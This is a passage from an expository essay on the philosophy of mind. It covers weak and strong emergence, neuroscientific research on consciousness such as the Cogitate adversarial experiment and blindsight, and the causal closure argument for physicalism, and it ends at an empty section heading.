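Suppose a brain state can make someone reach for water, make her say that she is thirsty, and produce a particular trace on a scanner. If thirst is weakly emergent, it might have only the first two of these powers. It then differs from the brain state because it has fewer powers, but the two do not compete to move her arm, because they share a single power to do so. Thirst also explains the reaching better than the exact brain state does, since she would still have reached for the glass if a slightly different brain state had made her thirsty. If thirst is strongly emergent, it contributes something that the brain state could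 not do on its own. This requires physical events without sufficient physical causes, and whether physics allows them is a separate question.

Defining emergence in this way has two advantages. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, points out that scientists are good at tracing causes, so the definition makes the dispute at least partly open to evidence. It also gives emergentists and their opponents a shared idea of what they disagree about.

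An obvious worry is that strong emergence is impossible. If a brain state produces thirst, and thirst has a new power to move an arm, then the brain state can also move the arm, by producing thirst, so the power isn't new. One of Wilson's answers is to ask which basic interactions a power comes from. Gravity and electromagnetism are physical interactions. If the power to move the arm needs a non-physical one, it is new relative to physics, even though the brain state has it indirectly. She adds that physicists have proposed new basic interactions before. They introduced the weak nuclear interaction when the decay of certain nuclei seemed to violate conservation laws, and similar experiments could in principle provide evidence for strong emergence.

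The definition of weak emergence is open to the same doubt as realization physicalism, since pain might have only physical powers and still have a non-physical feel. Wilson replies that differences in how experiences feel always make a causal difference, so a state's powers fully incorporate its feel. The causal claim is plausible for people in our world, since a worse pain normally makes them behave differently. But Chalmers could accept the correlation and explain it by psychophysical laws. Wilson needs the stronger claim that there is nothing more to a state's feel than its powers.

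Wilson concludes that consciousness is plausibly weakly emergent. She thinks that our experiences are less specific than the brain states underlying them, much as being red is less specific than being scarlet, and that a less specific feature has a subset of the powers of a more specific one. She rejects the main arguments that consciousness is strongly emergent, but thinks there is good reason to believe in a strongly emergent kind of free will.

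Because writers define the terms differently, one writer's weak emergence can be another's strong emergence:

| Case | Chalmers | Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tornado, if someone could in principle deduce it from the movements of air molecules | Weak | Epistemological | Weak, if it has only some of the powers of its base |
| An experience that depends on a psychophysical law and has no effects of its own | Strong | Weak ontological | Not emergent in either sense |
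| An experience that depends on such a law and has a new power | Strong | Strong ontological | Strong |

Only the tornado is compatible with physicalism.

### Searle's attempt at a middle position

The philosopher John Searle thought the choice between physicalism and dualism was a mistake. On his view, which he named biological naturalism, consciousness is both caused by brain processes and realized in the brain. He compared it to the liquidity of water. The behaviour of the molecules makes the water as a whole liquid, although no single molecule is liquid. He considered consciousness an ordinary biological feature of brains, as digestion is of stomachs. But he held that no third-person description can capture it, because a pain, for example, exists only as somebody's experience.

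The standard objection is that this position is unstable. Hilbert and Sartenaer trace this objection to Stephen Pepper, who argued in 1926 that emergentism must collapse into either materialism or dualism. Applied to Searle, the argument is that nothing causes itself, so if brain processes cause a pain, the pain must be something other than those processes. If the pain is related to the brain as liquidity is to water, it is nothing more than what the neurons are doing, and Searle is a physicalist. If it is something more, a complete physical description omits a real feature of the brain, and he is a property dualist.

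Searle answered both halves. He said that a cause need not come before its effect or be a separate event, since the arrangement of a table's molecules causes the table to be solid at the same time. As for dualism, he argued in "Reductionism and the Irreducibility of Consciousness" (reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence*, 2007) that consciousness is irreducible only because of how we choose our definitions. When scientists found out what makes things feel hot, they redefined heat as the motion of molecules and set the feeling aside. We could also redefine pain as a pattern of nerve activity, but this would be pointless because the feeling is what interests us about pain. Searle added that consciousness has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons, so it is not an extra thing.

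The point about heat is a good one, but it does not remove the difficulty. Scientists could explain heat without explaining why hot things feel as they do, because they had set the feeling aside. An explanation of pain cannot do this, because the feeling is what needs explaining. Searle may be right that "mental" and "physical" are poor labels, but we can still ask whether an exact physical copy of a brain would have to be conscious even in a world with different basic laws. If it would, Searle must explain why, and he cannot give the realization physicalist's explanation, because he denied that experiences can be defined by what they do. If it would not, consciousness depends on a psychophysical law, whether or not he accepts the name "dualist".

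### What scientists mean by the word

Physicists often use "emergent" more broadly than either of Chalmers's definitions. In the survey *Emergence* (2025), the physicist McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its individual parts lack. For example, gold is shiny but a gold atom isn't, and diamond is hard while graphite is soft, although both consist of carbon atoms. McKenzie notes that people also associate emergence with unpredictability and irreducibility, but that nobody has shown these to be necessary. Chalmers considered a similar definition and thought it too broad to be interesting, since file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. This breadth hardly matters to a physicist studying metals, but it matters a great deal for the mind–body problem, because identity theorists and strong emergentists can all agree that brains are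 conscious and single neurons are not.

Researchers who study complex systems usually use "emergence" more narrowly, for systems whose behaviour is not a simple sum of what the parts do, or whose future nobody can predict without simulating every step. A tornado, for example, is nothing over and above moving air, but nobody can deduce its arrival far in advance, because tiny differences in the weather today can determine whether and where one forms. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind reports that scientists almost always use "emergence" in this sort of sense, to describe limits on what we can work out.

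Mill and Broad had some excuse for treating unpredictability as a sign of new basic laws. Wilson explains that scientists have since found and built many complex systems, such as the Game of Life, that are unpredictable but clearly involve no new laws. So the brain's enormous complexity, with billions of cells whose effects do not simply add up, is not evidence that consciousness is strongly emergent. It does not show that consciousness is weakly emergent either, because complexity makes a deduction about a system hard to find whether or not one exists.

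Common examples can hide this problem. Water is wet, although a single molecule of it is not. But "wet" can mean that water clings to surfaces and soaks into cloth, or that it feels a certain way on the skin. Physicists can explain the clinging by the attraction between molecules. The feeling is an experience, so anyone who uses it to illustrate how experience emerges is assuming what they need to explain. Similarly, the shininess of gold can mean how the metal reflects light or how it looks to us.

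Calling something emergent does not explain it. The rules and the starting pattern explain the glider, and the shape of water molecules and the law of electrical attraction explain why water is cohesive. If a neuroscientist says that pain is weakly emergent, she is claiming that a comparable explanation exists, which somebody still has to find. If she says that pain is strongly emergent, she is claiming that no such explanation exists and that a basic law connects the brain to the pain. Such a law could explain why a particular injury hurts, just as the law of gravity explains why a particular apple falls, but nothing more basic would explain the law. Chalmers can fairly reply that physicists don't explain their most basic laws either.

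## What brain research shows about consciousness

Neuroscientists cannot yet explain why any brain activity feels like something, but they can find out which activity accompanies which experience and how changing the activity affects the experience. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the neural correlates of consciousness. The neural correlate of an experience is the smallest set of brain events sufficient for it, such as the least activity that is enough to make someone see a face.

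### Correlation, cause, constitution and identity

Brain activity might correlate with experience, cause it, constitute it or be identical to it, and people often confuse these four relations. A football match illustrates the differences. The noise of the crowd correlates with the match, the referee's whistle causes it to start, and the players' running and kicking constitute it, meaning that the match consists of them. Identity is a stronger claim, because a match identical to exactly those movements could not have included one more pass, and most of us think that the same match could have.

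To find brain activity that correlates with experience, experimenters try to hold everything constant except the experience. For example, when a viewer's eyes see different pictures, she usually experiences one for a few seconds and then the other, although the pictures haven't changed. In the 1990s Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report these switches and recorded from single nerve cells in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. About a fifth of the cells in the earliest visual areas changed their activity with the monkeys' reports, compared with about 90 percent in an area further forward that responds to whole objects.

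Those cells might still be more like the crowd or the whistle than the players. Researchers have to change brain activity to show that it influences experience. Showing that the activity constitutes the experience is harder, because removing a mere cause can also remove the experience. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that constitution is nevertheless what scientists want to understand. They can make progress by ruling out activity that is only a cause. Damage to the eyes prevents people from seeing, but people who lose their sight as adults often go on dreaming in images, so activity in the eyes causes visual experience but is not part of it.

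Experiments of these kinds cannot establish that conscious states are identical to brain states, because we would expect the same results if new laws linked two distinct kinds of state. Whether simplicity favours identity is a philosophical question.

### Changing the brain

Anaesthetics can remove experience altogether. Marcello Massimini and colleagues found a way to measure the accompanying changes in the brain. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and use a brief pulse to activate a patch of cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record the response. In people who are awake, the activity spreads to other areas in a complicated, changing pattern. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, it stays near the coil or spreads as a simple wave. The researchers compress the recording with an algorithm like those that shrink computer files. Complicated patterns compress less, so they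 score higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues calibrated this score on 150 people who could describe their experiences, either at the time or after waking. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. The conscious group included people under ketamine, who do not respond to anything but often report vivid dreams afterwards. The team then tested 81 patients with severe brain injuries. The score was above the threshold for 36 of the 38 who showed slight signs of awareness and 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state. Because nobody could ask those nine patients, it is unclear whether they were conscious or the measure fails for some injured brains.

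Electrical stimulation is more precise. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who can then describe what a small current does. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated an area that responds to faces while a patient looked at a doctor. He said the doctor's face had "metamorphosed". When the team only pretended to switch on the current, he noticed nothing. Kieran Fox and colleagues later collected reports from 67 patients after stimulating 1,537 sites. Stimulating areas devoted to the senses and movement often produced simple effects, such as flashes or tingling. Effects were much rarer in areas that combine information from many sources. Those areas might contribute less to experience, or a crude burst of current might be unable to imitate what they normally do.

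Brain damage can remove one aspect of experience and leave others. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described L.M., a woman with damage on both sides of her brain who could recognise colours and objects but was almost unable to see movement. Tea pouring into a cup looked frozen to her, and people would suddenly be in a different place. Other patients lose colour vision. Seth Bouvier and Stephen Engel reviewed 92 such cases in 2006 and found that the damage tended to overlap in one region on the underside of the visual cortex. But damage from strokes can cross the boundaries between brain areas, and most of these patients had other visual problems.

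In the most puzzling cases, patients can use information that they say they don't experience. After surgeons removed part of the visual cortex of a man known as D.B., he said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues asked him to guess anyway. He could point to spots of light there and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones far more accurately than chance. His success astonished him. Some researchers suspect that people with this condition, called blindsight, have faint experiences that they hesitate to call seeing.

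### Three theories of the circuits involved

Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed from an idea of Bernard Baars, links experience to the broadcasting of information. Many specialised circuits work at once without our experiencing what they do. On this theory, we experience a word on a screen only if a network of cells with long connections amplifies the signal and makes it available for speech, memory and planning. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important in this network. Workspace theorists call the sudden amplification "ignition", and their best evidence for it is that ignition seems to be all or nothing. People who look for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, note that viewers tend either to see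 that target or to miss it, with little in between.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. Tononi concludes that the system must influence itself as a whole, which is measured by a quantity called phi. Roughly, phi is how much influence over its own past and future states a network would lose if it were cut in two where the cut would matter least. The light sensor of a digital camera has a phi of zero because its detectors do not affect one another. A network in which signals travel in only one direction also has a phi of zero. Tononi and his colleagues expect phi to be highest at the back of the cortex, where neighbouring cells form dense two-way grids. Nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory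 pseudoscience.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory does not require information to reach the prefrontal cortex for us to experience it. When someone looks at a picture, signals pass forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second, and Lamme thinks we experience nothing at this stage. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. We might therefore experience more than we can report, as Block believes. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested the role of the returning signals in 2001. A magnetic pulse over a motion area makes people see a moving flash. When the experimenters applied a second pulse about 5 to 45 milliseconds later to the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, people often saw no movement or no flash at all. The timing suggests that the second pulse disrupted signals on their way back. This is good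 evidence that returning signals matter for seeing, but it does not show that they are enough to produce experience.

### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of a theory can usually find an experiment that favours it. Mudrik et al. (2025) describe a study showing that one can predict which theory an experiment will support from its designers' choice of methods alone. One remedy is an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design an experiment together. The Cogitate Consortium carried out the largest of these and published it in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

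| Question | Workspace theorists' prediction | Integrated information theorists' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what someone sees? | The prefrontal cortex must have it | The back of the cortex has the most, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing |
| What happens while someone keeps seeing the same picture? | Brief prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture lasts |
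| Which areas work in step? | The prefrontal cortex and areas for faces or objects, briefly | Early visual areas and areas for faces or objects, throughout |

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, all easy to see, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few targets. The analysts concentrated on pictures that were irrelevant to this task, so that brain activity would reflect seeing the picture and not doing the task. Researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients.

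The analysts first trained computer programs to identify what a patient was looking at from the electrode recordings. With recordings from the back of the cortex, the programs could tell faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time. With recordings from the prefrontal cortex, their accuracy was about 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. Both results matched the predictions. But the programs could tell which way a face was pointing only from the back of the cortex. The patients presumably saw which way the faces pointed, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything we experience, this information should have been there too.

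The second test was worse for workspace theorists. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded a burst of activity when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts at both its appearance and its disappearance. A viewer's experience clearly changes when a face is replaced by a blank screen, and the theory does not explain how the workspace registers this. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theorists had predicted. But information there about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen.

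The third test went against both theories on the measure that everyone had agreed on. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony at high frequencies between areas at the back of the cortex, but these areas synchronized only briefly and at low frequencies. Workspace theorists had expected links between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas, but the analysts found no sign of them in the electrode recordings using the agreed measure. When they tried a different measure afterwards, they did find such links at about the predicted time.

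Integrated information theorists conceded that the data did not support their prediction about synchrony. They blamed the small number of electrodes in the early visual areas, 12 compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and suggested that they might have picked the wrong frequencies. Workspace theorists had to accept that the second burst had not appeared, but *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* emphasises that the first burst came when they had predicted, however long the picture lasted. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the second burst was missing. The electrodes could detect bursts at the end of a picture, since they did so in visual areas.

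Neither side gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen this, since their experiment tested where in the brain each theory's supporters expect to find the mechanism, not the theory's central idea. A workspace theorist can place the workspace elsewhere in the brain, and an integrated information theorist can say that phi is high in a different area. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige add that rival theories often share predictions. For example, recurrent processing theorists also expect to find information about pictures at the back of the cortex, so finding it there cannot favour integrated information theory over recurrent processing theory.

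### Doubts about the search

The Cogitate experiment was unusual in testing two theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite a survey of experiments on such theories, which found that only 7 percent tested more than one theory and only 15 percent ended up challenging one. They say the field seems to have reached an "uneasy stasis", and recommend more collaborations between rivals, more interventions and more attention to what experiences are like. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up, now under way, that will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

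Others think the problem is more basic. According to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness have not been worth the effort. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate experiment, trace the problem to the common assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of experience. They suggest that experience may be much more uneven. If they are right, researchers may have been looking for brain activity that lasts as long as a picture is shown, when the experience of it does not last that long. But this would be hard to check without an independent way to tell when an experience stops.

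The neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron propose in *The Neuroscientist* that the most basic kind of consciousness arises in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and helps to control breathing and sleep. Neuroscientists usually regard the brainstem as something like a power supply that the cortex needs to produce experience. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, and Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, reported the proposal in November.

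Their main evidence is pain. Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see flashes, but stimulating the cortex very rarely hurts. In 2012, Laure Mazzola and colleagues analysed 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients and found that only 60 caused pain. Damage to the cortex does not abolish pain either, as Devor argued in 2007. Dolan mentions a patient who could still feel pain despite extensive damage to the areas that most researchers think process it. By contrast, when Devor's team injected tiny amounts of anaesthetic into one part of the brainstem in rats, the animals became as unresponsive as they would under general anaesthesia.

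Devor and Baron also point to children born with most of the cortex missing, a condition called hydranencephaly. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week in 2004 with five families with such children. Doctors often classify these children as vegetative, but Merker saw them giggle. Starr reports that others respond to familiar people and seem to have preferences.

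This evidence makes it doubtful that pain depends on any single area of cortex, but it is weaker evidence that pain arises in the brainstem. Pain may need activity across several cortical areas at once, which one electrode could not produce. Mazzola's 60 cases were also concentrated in one small region deep in the cortex, which is hard to explain if the cortex has no special role. The rat results show only that the brainstem is necessary, which nobody disputes. The children's behaviour is the strongest evidence, provided it is a sign of experience. Devor and Baron also use "phenomenal consciousness" more narrowly than most philosophers, to mean the bare sense of being a subject, which remains when we close our eyes and cover our ears. Even if the brainstem produced that sense, the cortex might still produce the experience of red.

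### The dependence on reports

Researchers cannot observe another person's experience, so in all of these experiments they infer it from what the person says or does, such as pressing a button. Someone who reports seeing a picture also has to remember it, classify it and decide what to press. Cohen et al. (2024) explain that researchers who compare seen with unseen pictures may therefore overestimate how much of the brain is involved in seeing.

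Some researchers avoid asking participants to report what they see. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people a different picture in each eye and inferred which one they were seeing from their eye movements and pupil size. When participants didn't have to report anything, frontal areas of the brain were much less active when perception switched between the pictures. But the researchers could rely on the eye measurements only because they had compared them with reports in other trials. Participants may also have thought about the pictures without being asked to. Schlicht argues in *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically* that scientists must decide how experience is related to attention and report before they can interpret such data, so the data cannot settle that question.

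People can also be conscious without being able to report it. In 2010 Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness and asked them to imagine playing tennis or walking around their homes, which activate different brain areas. Five patients produced the right activity on request, and one of them used the two kinds of imagining to answer yes-or-no questions. The evidence for experience was still that the patients understood and responded, though through a scan instead of speech. The test would have missed a patient who had experiences but could not understand the request.

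Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this dependence on reports to attack some theories of consciousness in 2019. Their "unfolding argument" concerns theories that say experience requires signals to loop back, such as integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. Suppose three cells pass signals round in a loop for ten steps. We could instead build a row of ten copies of the three cells, one for each step, in which each copy sends its signals on to the next and none goes back. This unfolded network needs many more cells, but it gives the same output for every input. The argument then runs as follows:

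1. Scientists find out whether something is conscious from its reports and other behaviour. They can't simply read it off the brain activity, because what that activity tells us about consciousness is the question.
2. For any network with loops, there could be an unfolded network without loops that behaves in the same way.
3. So no experiment could show that the looped network is conscious and the unfolded one is not.

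If a theorist insists that only the looped network is conscious, Doerig and colleagues think the theory is outside science. If the theorist accepts that both networks are conscious, the theory is false, because consciousness does not require loops.

Marius Usher replied in 2021 that the two networks behave alike only if nobody interferes with them. Damaging one cell in the loop directly affects all the later steps, whereas the corresponding damage to the unfolded network affects one copy out of ten. Experimenters could therefore tell the networks apart by intervening. Usher is right, but finding out how a network is built does not show whether it has experiences. If the unfolded network went on producing the words "I see red", we would still have to decide whether those words reflected an experience.

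The argument is less damaging to research on humans. Pascual-Leone and Walsh disrupted a loop in people everyone takes to be conscious, and those people said the movement had gone. The experiment did not require comparing a person with an unfolded copy. Their results are evidence about what loops do in human brains, even if no experiment could show whether something built very differently would need them.

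### What follows on any view of the mind

If other people's reports are usually honest and roughly accurate, then experience depends on the brain in great detail. L.M. lost the experience of movement but kept the experience of colour, and an electrical current in the right place in the brain changed how one face looked. A property dualist's psychophysical laws must therefore link particular kinds of brain activity to particular kinds of experience. Substance dualists can say that a soul needs the brain as an instrument, but they also have to explain why damage to the instrument changes what the soul experiences as well as what the body does. The main evidence offered for experience without a working brain is disputed reports of experience during cardiac arrest.

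Blindsight and anaesthesia also challenge views on which experience arises easily. The visual system can guide a person's hand towards a light he says he doesn't see, and an anaesthetised brain still has billions of living cells. Physicalists have to explain what distinguishes conscious brain activity from the rest. Dualists do too, because their laws must apply to only some brain activity, and panpsychists have to explain why the tiny experiences they attribute to matter add up to a person's experience only some of the time.

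The disagreement between Devor and the workspace theorists also does not depend on metaphysics. A dualist could believe the basic laws apply to the brainstem, and a physicalist could believe pain is a state of the cortex. To judge whether an unresponsive patient is in pain, doctors need to know which circuits matter, but not whether pain is identical to the activity in those circuits.

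## The argument from causal closure

Identity theorists and property dualists expect the same results from brain research. The argument from causal closure is an attempt to decide between them based on what experiences cause. Vicente (2006) writes in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics* that a growing number of philosophers consider it the best argument for physicalism, and perhaps the only good one.

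Suppose a man puts his hand in a bucket of ice water. After a minute the ache is more than he can stand, and he pulls his hand out. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Mental causation: conscious events, such as the ache, cause bodily movements.
2. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. No double causation: such movements do not regularly have two independent causes, each of which would have been enough.
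4. So the conscious events that cause bodily movements are physical.

The man's hand moves because muscles in his arm contract. They contract because of signals from his motor cortex, which result from earlier activity in his brain, which began when the cold stimulated nerve endings in his skin. If closure is true, the physical events in this chain are enough to make the hand move. But the ache made it move too. If the ache is not one of the physical events, the movement has two separate causes, like the death of a man hit by a bullet and lightning at the same moment. That might happen once, but it is hard to believe that it happens whenever somebody acts on a pain. So the ache must be part of the physical chain.

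The conclusion covers only experiences that have physical effects, so an experience without them could be non-physical even if all three premises were true. But Montero remarks in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that it would be odd if only the part of the mind that has physical effects were physical.

### What closure has to mean

Closure does not imply that everything is physical, since someone can accept it and still believe in non-physical numbers or moral truths, provided these have no physical effects. Montero takes "physical" to mean "not fundamentally mental", much as she does in her paper with Papineau. Otherwise closure could be true even if physicists discovered basic mental forces.

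Some physicalists prefer a stronger principle, that physical events have only physical causes, which makes the premise about double causation unnecessary. But Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, objects that this principle begs the question, because anyone who thinks a non-physical ache can move a hand already rejects it.

Lowe also finds a gap in the ordinary version. Suppose activity in the man's brain a tenth of a second before his hand moves produces a non-physical ache, and a hundredth of a second later the ache produces the further brain activity that moves the hand. The earlier activity is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, because it sets off everything that follows. The ache is a link in this causal chain, not a second, independent cause, so all three premises are true even though the ache is not physical.

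Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, closes this gap by requiring a sufficient *immediate* physical cause, with no non-physical link on the way. Lowe replies that such principles go beyond the evidence, since they imply that enough physical activity to move the hand was present at every moment, including the moment of the ache, whether or not anyone has checked. He is right that this needs evidence, but physiologists can investigate it. If the ache were a necessary non-physical link, some nerve cell would have to fire when the physical influences on it were not enough to make it do so.

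### How scientists came to accept closure

Papineau argues that belief in closure has followed developments in science rather than philosophical fashion. René Descartes thought that collisions conserve "quantity of motion", mass multiplied by speed regardless of direction. A car going round a bend at a steady speed keeps the same quantity of motion. So a mind could steer particles in the brain without breaking Descartes's law, provided it did not change their speed.

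Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz pointed out that the law was wrong. Collisions conserve momentum, which depends on direction as well as speed, and (in the cases he considered) kinetic energy, the energy of movement. Leibniz also held that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it. Together these claims left no way for a mind to change how matter moves. But instead of concluding that minds are physical, Leibniz thought that God had set up minds and bodies to run in step without affecting each other.

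Isaac Newton's physics, which replaced this picture at the end of the seventeenth century, again allowed minds to affect matter. Newton accepted forces, such as gravity, that act without any collision, and his laws did not limit how many kinds there were. His followers added magnetic and chemical forces, as well as vital forces in living things and mental forces in creatures with minds. The original laws did not even rule out mental forces that arise spontaneously.

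In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists concluded that all forces conserve the sum of kinetic energy and potential energy (the energy stored in a raised weight, for example). Hermann von Helmholtz, who gave the principle its general mathematical form in 1847, used it to argue against the vital force. If such a force could switch off a stone's weight, we could lift the stone without doing work, then switch its weight back on and let it do work as it fell. Repeating this would give us a perpetual motion machine.

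Helmholtz's argument rules out forces that come and go freely, but not mental forces that obey strict laws and return any energy they take up. Many Victorian scientists believed in something like this, and the phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), physiologists changed people's minds in the twentieth century by studying nerve cells in detail and finding only forces that also operate outside living bodies. By the middle of the century few scientists still believed in special mental or vital forces, and philosophers such as Smart, David Lewis and David Armstrong soon began to argue that mental states are brain states.

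Vicente notes, however, that the ancient Epicureans and Leibniz also believed in closure, on much less evidence than we have, and that in modern times the belief has tended to come and go with belief in conservation laws. This makes it tempting to derive closure directly from those laws.

### Why conservation of energy is not enough

Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that dualism violates the conservation of energy, because changing a particle's path takes energy and a non-physical mind would have none. This popular argument has several gaps. One is that mental energy might exist. W. D. Hart proposed a psychic energy that can turn into physical energy and back without changing the total energy.

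Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, argues that closure would not follow even if there were no such energy. Conservation would then prevent a mind from adding energy to the brain or taking it away. To get from there to closure, physicalists also have to assume:

- that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some;
- that a non-physical thing can affect a physical system only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in it or by redistributing them.

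Broad in effect denied the first assumption. He suggested that mental events might cause energy to pass from one part of the brain to another without adding any. Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* cites James Cornman, who argued in 1978 that Broad's proposal conserves energy but not momentum.

Gibb herself denies the second assumption. Her model relies on double prevention, which philosophers usually illustrate with a bombing raid. An enemy pilot is about to shoot down a bomber, but the bomber's fighter escort shoots the enemy down first, and the bomber destroys its target. The escort never touches the target or gives it any energy, yet without the escort the target would have survived. Gibb thinks that mental events similarly enable one physical event to cause another without supplying any energy themselves.

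Tiehen, who developed a related argument independently, imagines a billiard ball rolling towards a pocket. A ghostly substance is about to stop it, but a second ghostly substance blocks the first, and the ball drops in. Physicists watching would see nothing unusual, since the ball moves as their laws predict. But if the second substance had not acted, the ball would have stopped. If a cause is something that makes a difference to what happens, the second substance helped cause the ball to fall. Closure is then false in that world, even though every physical truth is the same there as in our world.

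Some philosophers reply that a real cause must pass on energy or some other conserved quantity, so neither the escort nor the ghostly substance is a cause. But then nerve signals wouldn't cause muscles to contract either, because they also work by double prevention. They release calcium ions, which shift a protein that had been stopping the muscle's filaments from gripping one another.

Tiehen's example shows that closure does not follow from the laws of physics alone. It gives us no reason to think that closure is false, because we have no evidence of anything nonphysical that would otherwise stop our hands from moving. If a dualist said instead that the mind blocks something physical, such as a signal that would have kept the hand still, the outcome would differ from what physical laws predict, and scientists could in principle detect the difference.

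Lowe also suggests that a mental event might connect the many chains of nerve activity that converge on an arm movement. He thinks these chains look like a coincidence when we trace them back, and he compares them to a man walking past a house just as a loose slate falls and kills him. This is a coincidence if the wind dislodged the slate, but not if a jealous neighbour had set a tripwire. Someone who knew only the physical events could identify sufficient physical causes of the arm movement and still miss the mental event that unites them, as the tripwire unites the walker and the slate. But a more ordinary explanation is that a single nerve cell can send signals to thousands of others, so chains that look independent near the muscles often have common sources further back.

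### How far anyone has looked

The case for closure therefore depends mainly on what scientists have found in living bodies. Around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater shut volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and compared the energy in their food with the heat and work they gave out. The totals agreed to within about 1 percent. But 1 percent of a day's food is more than 20 kilocalories, far more than a mind would need to set off a few nerve cells.

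In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre at different voltages. From these measurements they calculated that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and they observed a speed of 21.2. They explained the impulse using only electrical forces and the movement of ions, and physiologists have since explained signalling between cells in equally ordinary terms.

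Montero doubts that this is the right place to look for mental causes. If she walks through the alley behind her home only by day, her failure to see a cat is no evidence that no cat spends its nights there. Likewise, physiologists who look only for bodily causes of bodily movements might never find a mental one. She adds that anti-physicalists can claim to have found mental causes through introspection, in which we seem to be directly aware of them.

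The comparison with the cat is too generous to dualists. Physiologists could notice a mental force without looking for one, because they calculate what a cell should do given the ions and signals around it, and a force they had left out would make their calculations wrong. Astronomers found Neptune this way, after noticing errors in their predictions for Uranus. But the physiologists' best calculations concern single fibres and cells, often in tissue removed from the animal, and a dualist would expect an ache to act only in a brain that can feel one. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, many of which receive thousands of inputs, and nobody has checked whether every cell involved in a decision fires exactly when its inputs require. So the evidence is strong against a mental force that plays a large part in moving us, and considerably weaker against one that occasionally changes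 whether a few cells fire.

Tiehen raises a different difficulty. Many philosophers of physics think there is no causation in fundamental physics, because its basic laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time and connect whole states of the world, not particular causes with particular effects. If so, fundamental physics provides no examples of physical events with physical causes. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) holds that closure cannot be defined on the account of causation many scientists now use, which treats causes as things we could manipulate to change their effects. These are mostly problems of wording. Physicalists can say instead that earlier physical states and the laws of physics together determine later physical states, and the evidence from nerve cells supports this claim just as well.

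The closure principle also has to allow for chance. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events have no sufficient cause, and physical conditions determine only how probable they are. Papineau answers that anything that influences such an event must change its probability. Suppose physical conditions give a channel in a nerve cell a 50 percent chance of opening. If the chance is still 50 percent when the man's hand aches, the ache has no influence on the channel, and if the ache raises the chance to 60 percent, quantum mechanics is wrong about the brain.

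*Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) objects that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that the outcomes are merely random, when a series of outcomes might hide a non-physical influence. A single event could hide one. But aches regularly make people pull their hands away, and a regular influence would make the channels open, or open together, more or less often than quantum mechanics predicts.

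### Could pains do nothing?

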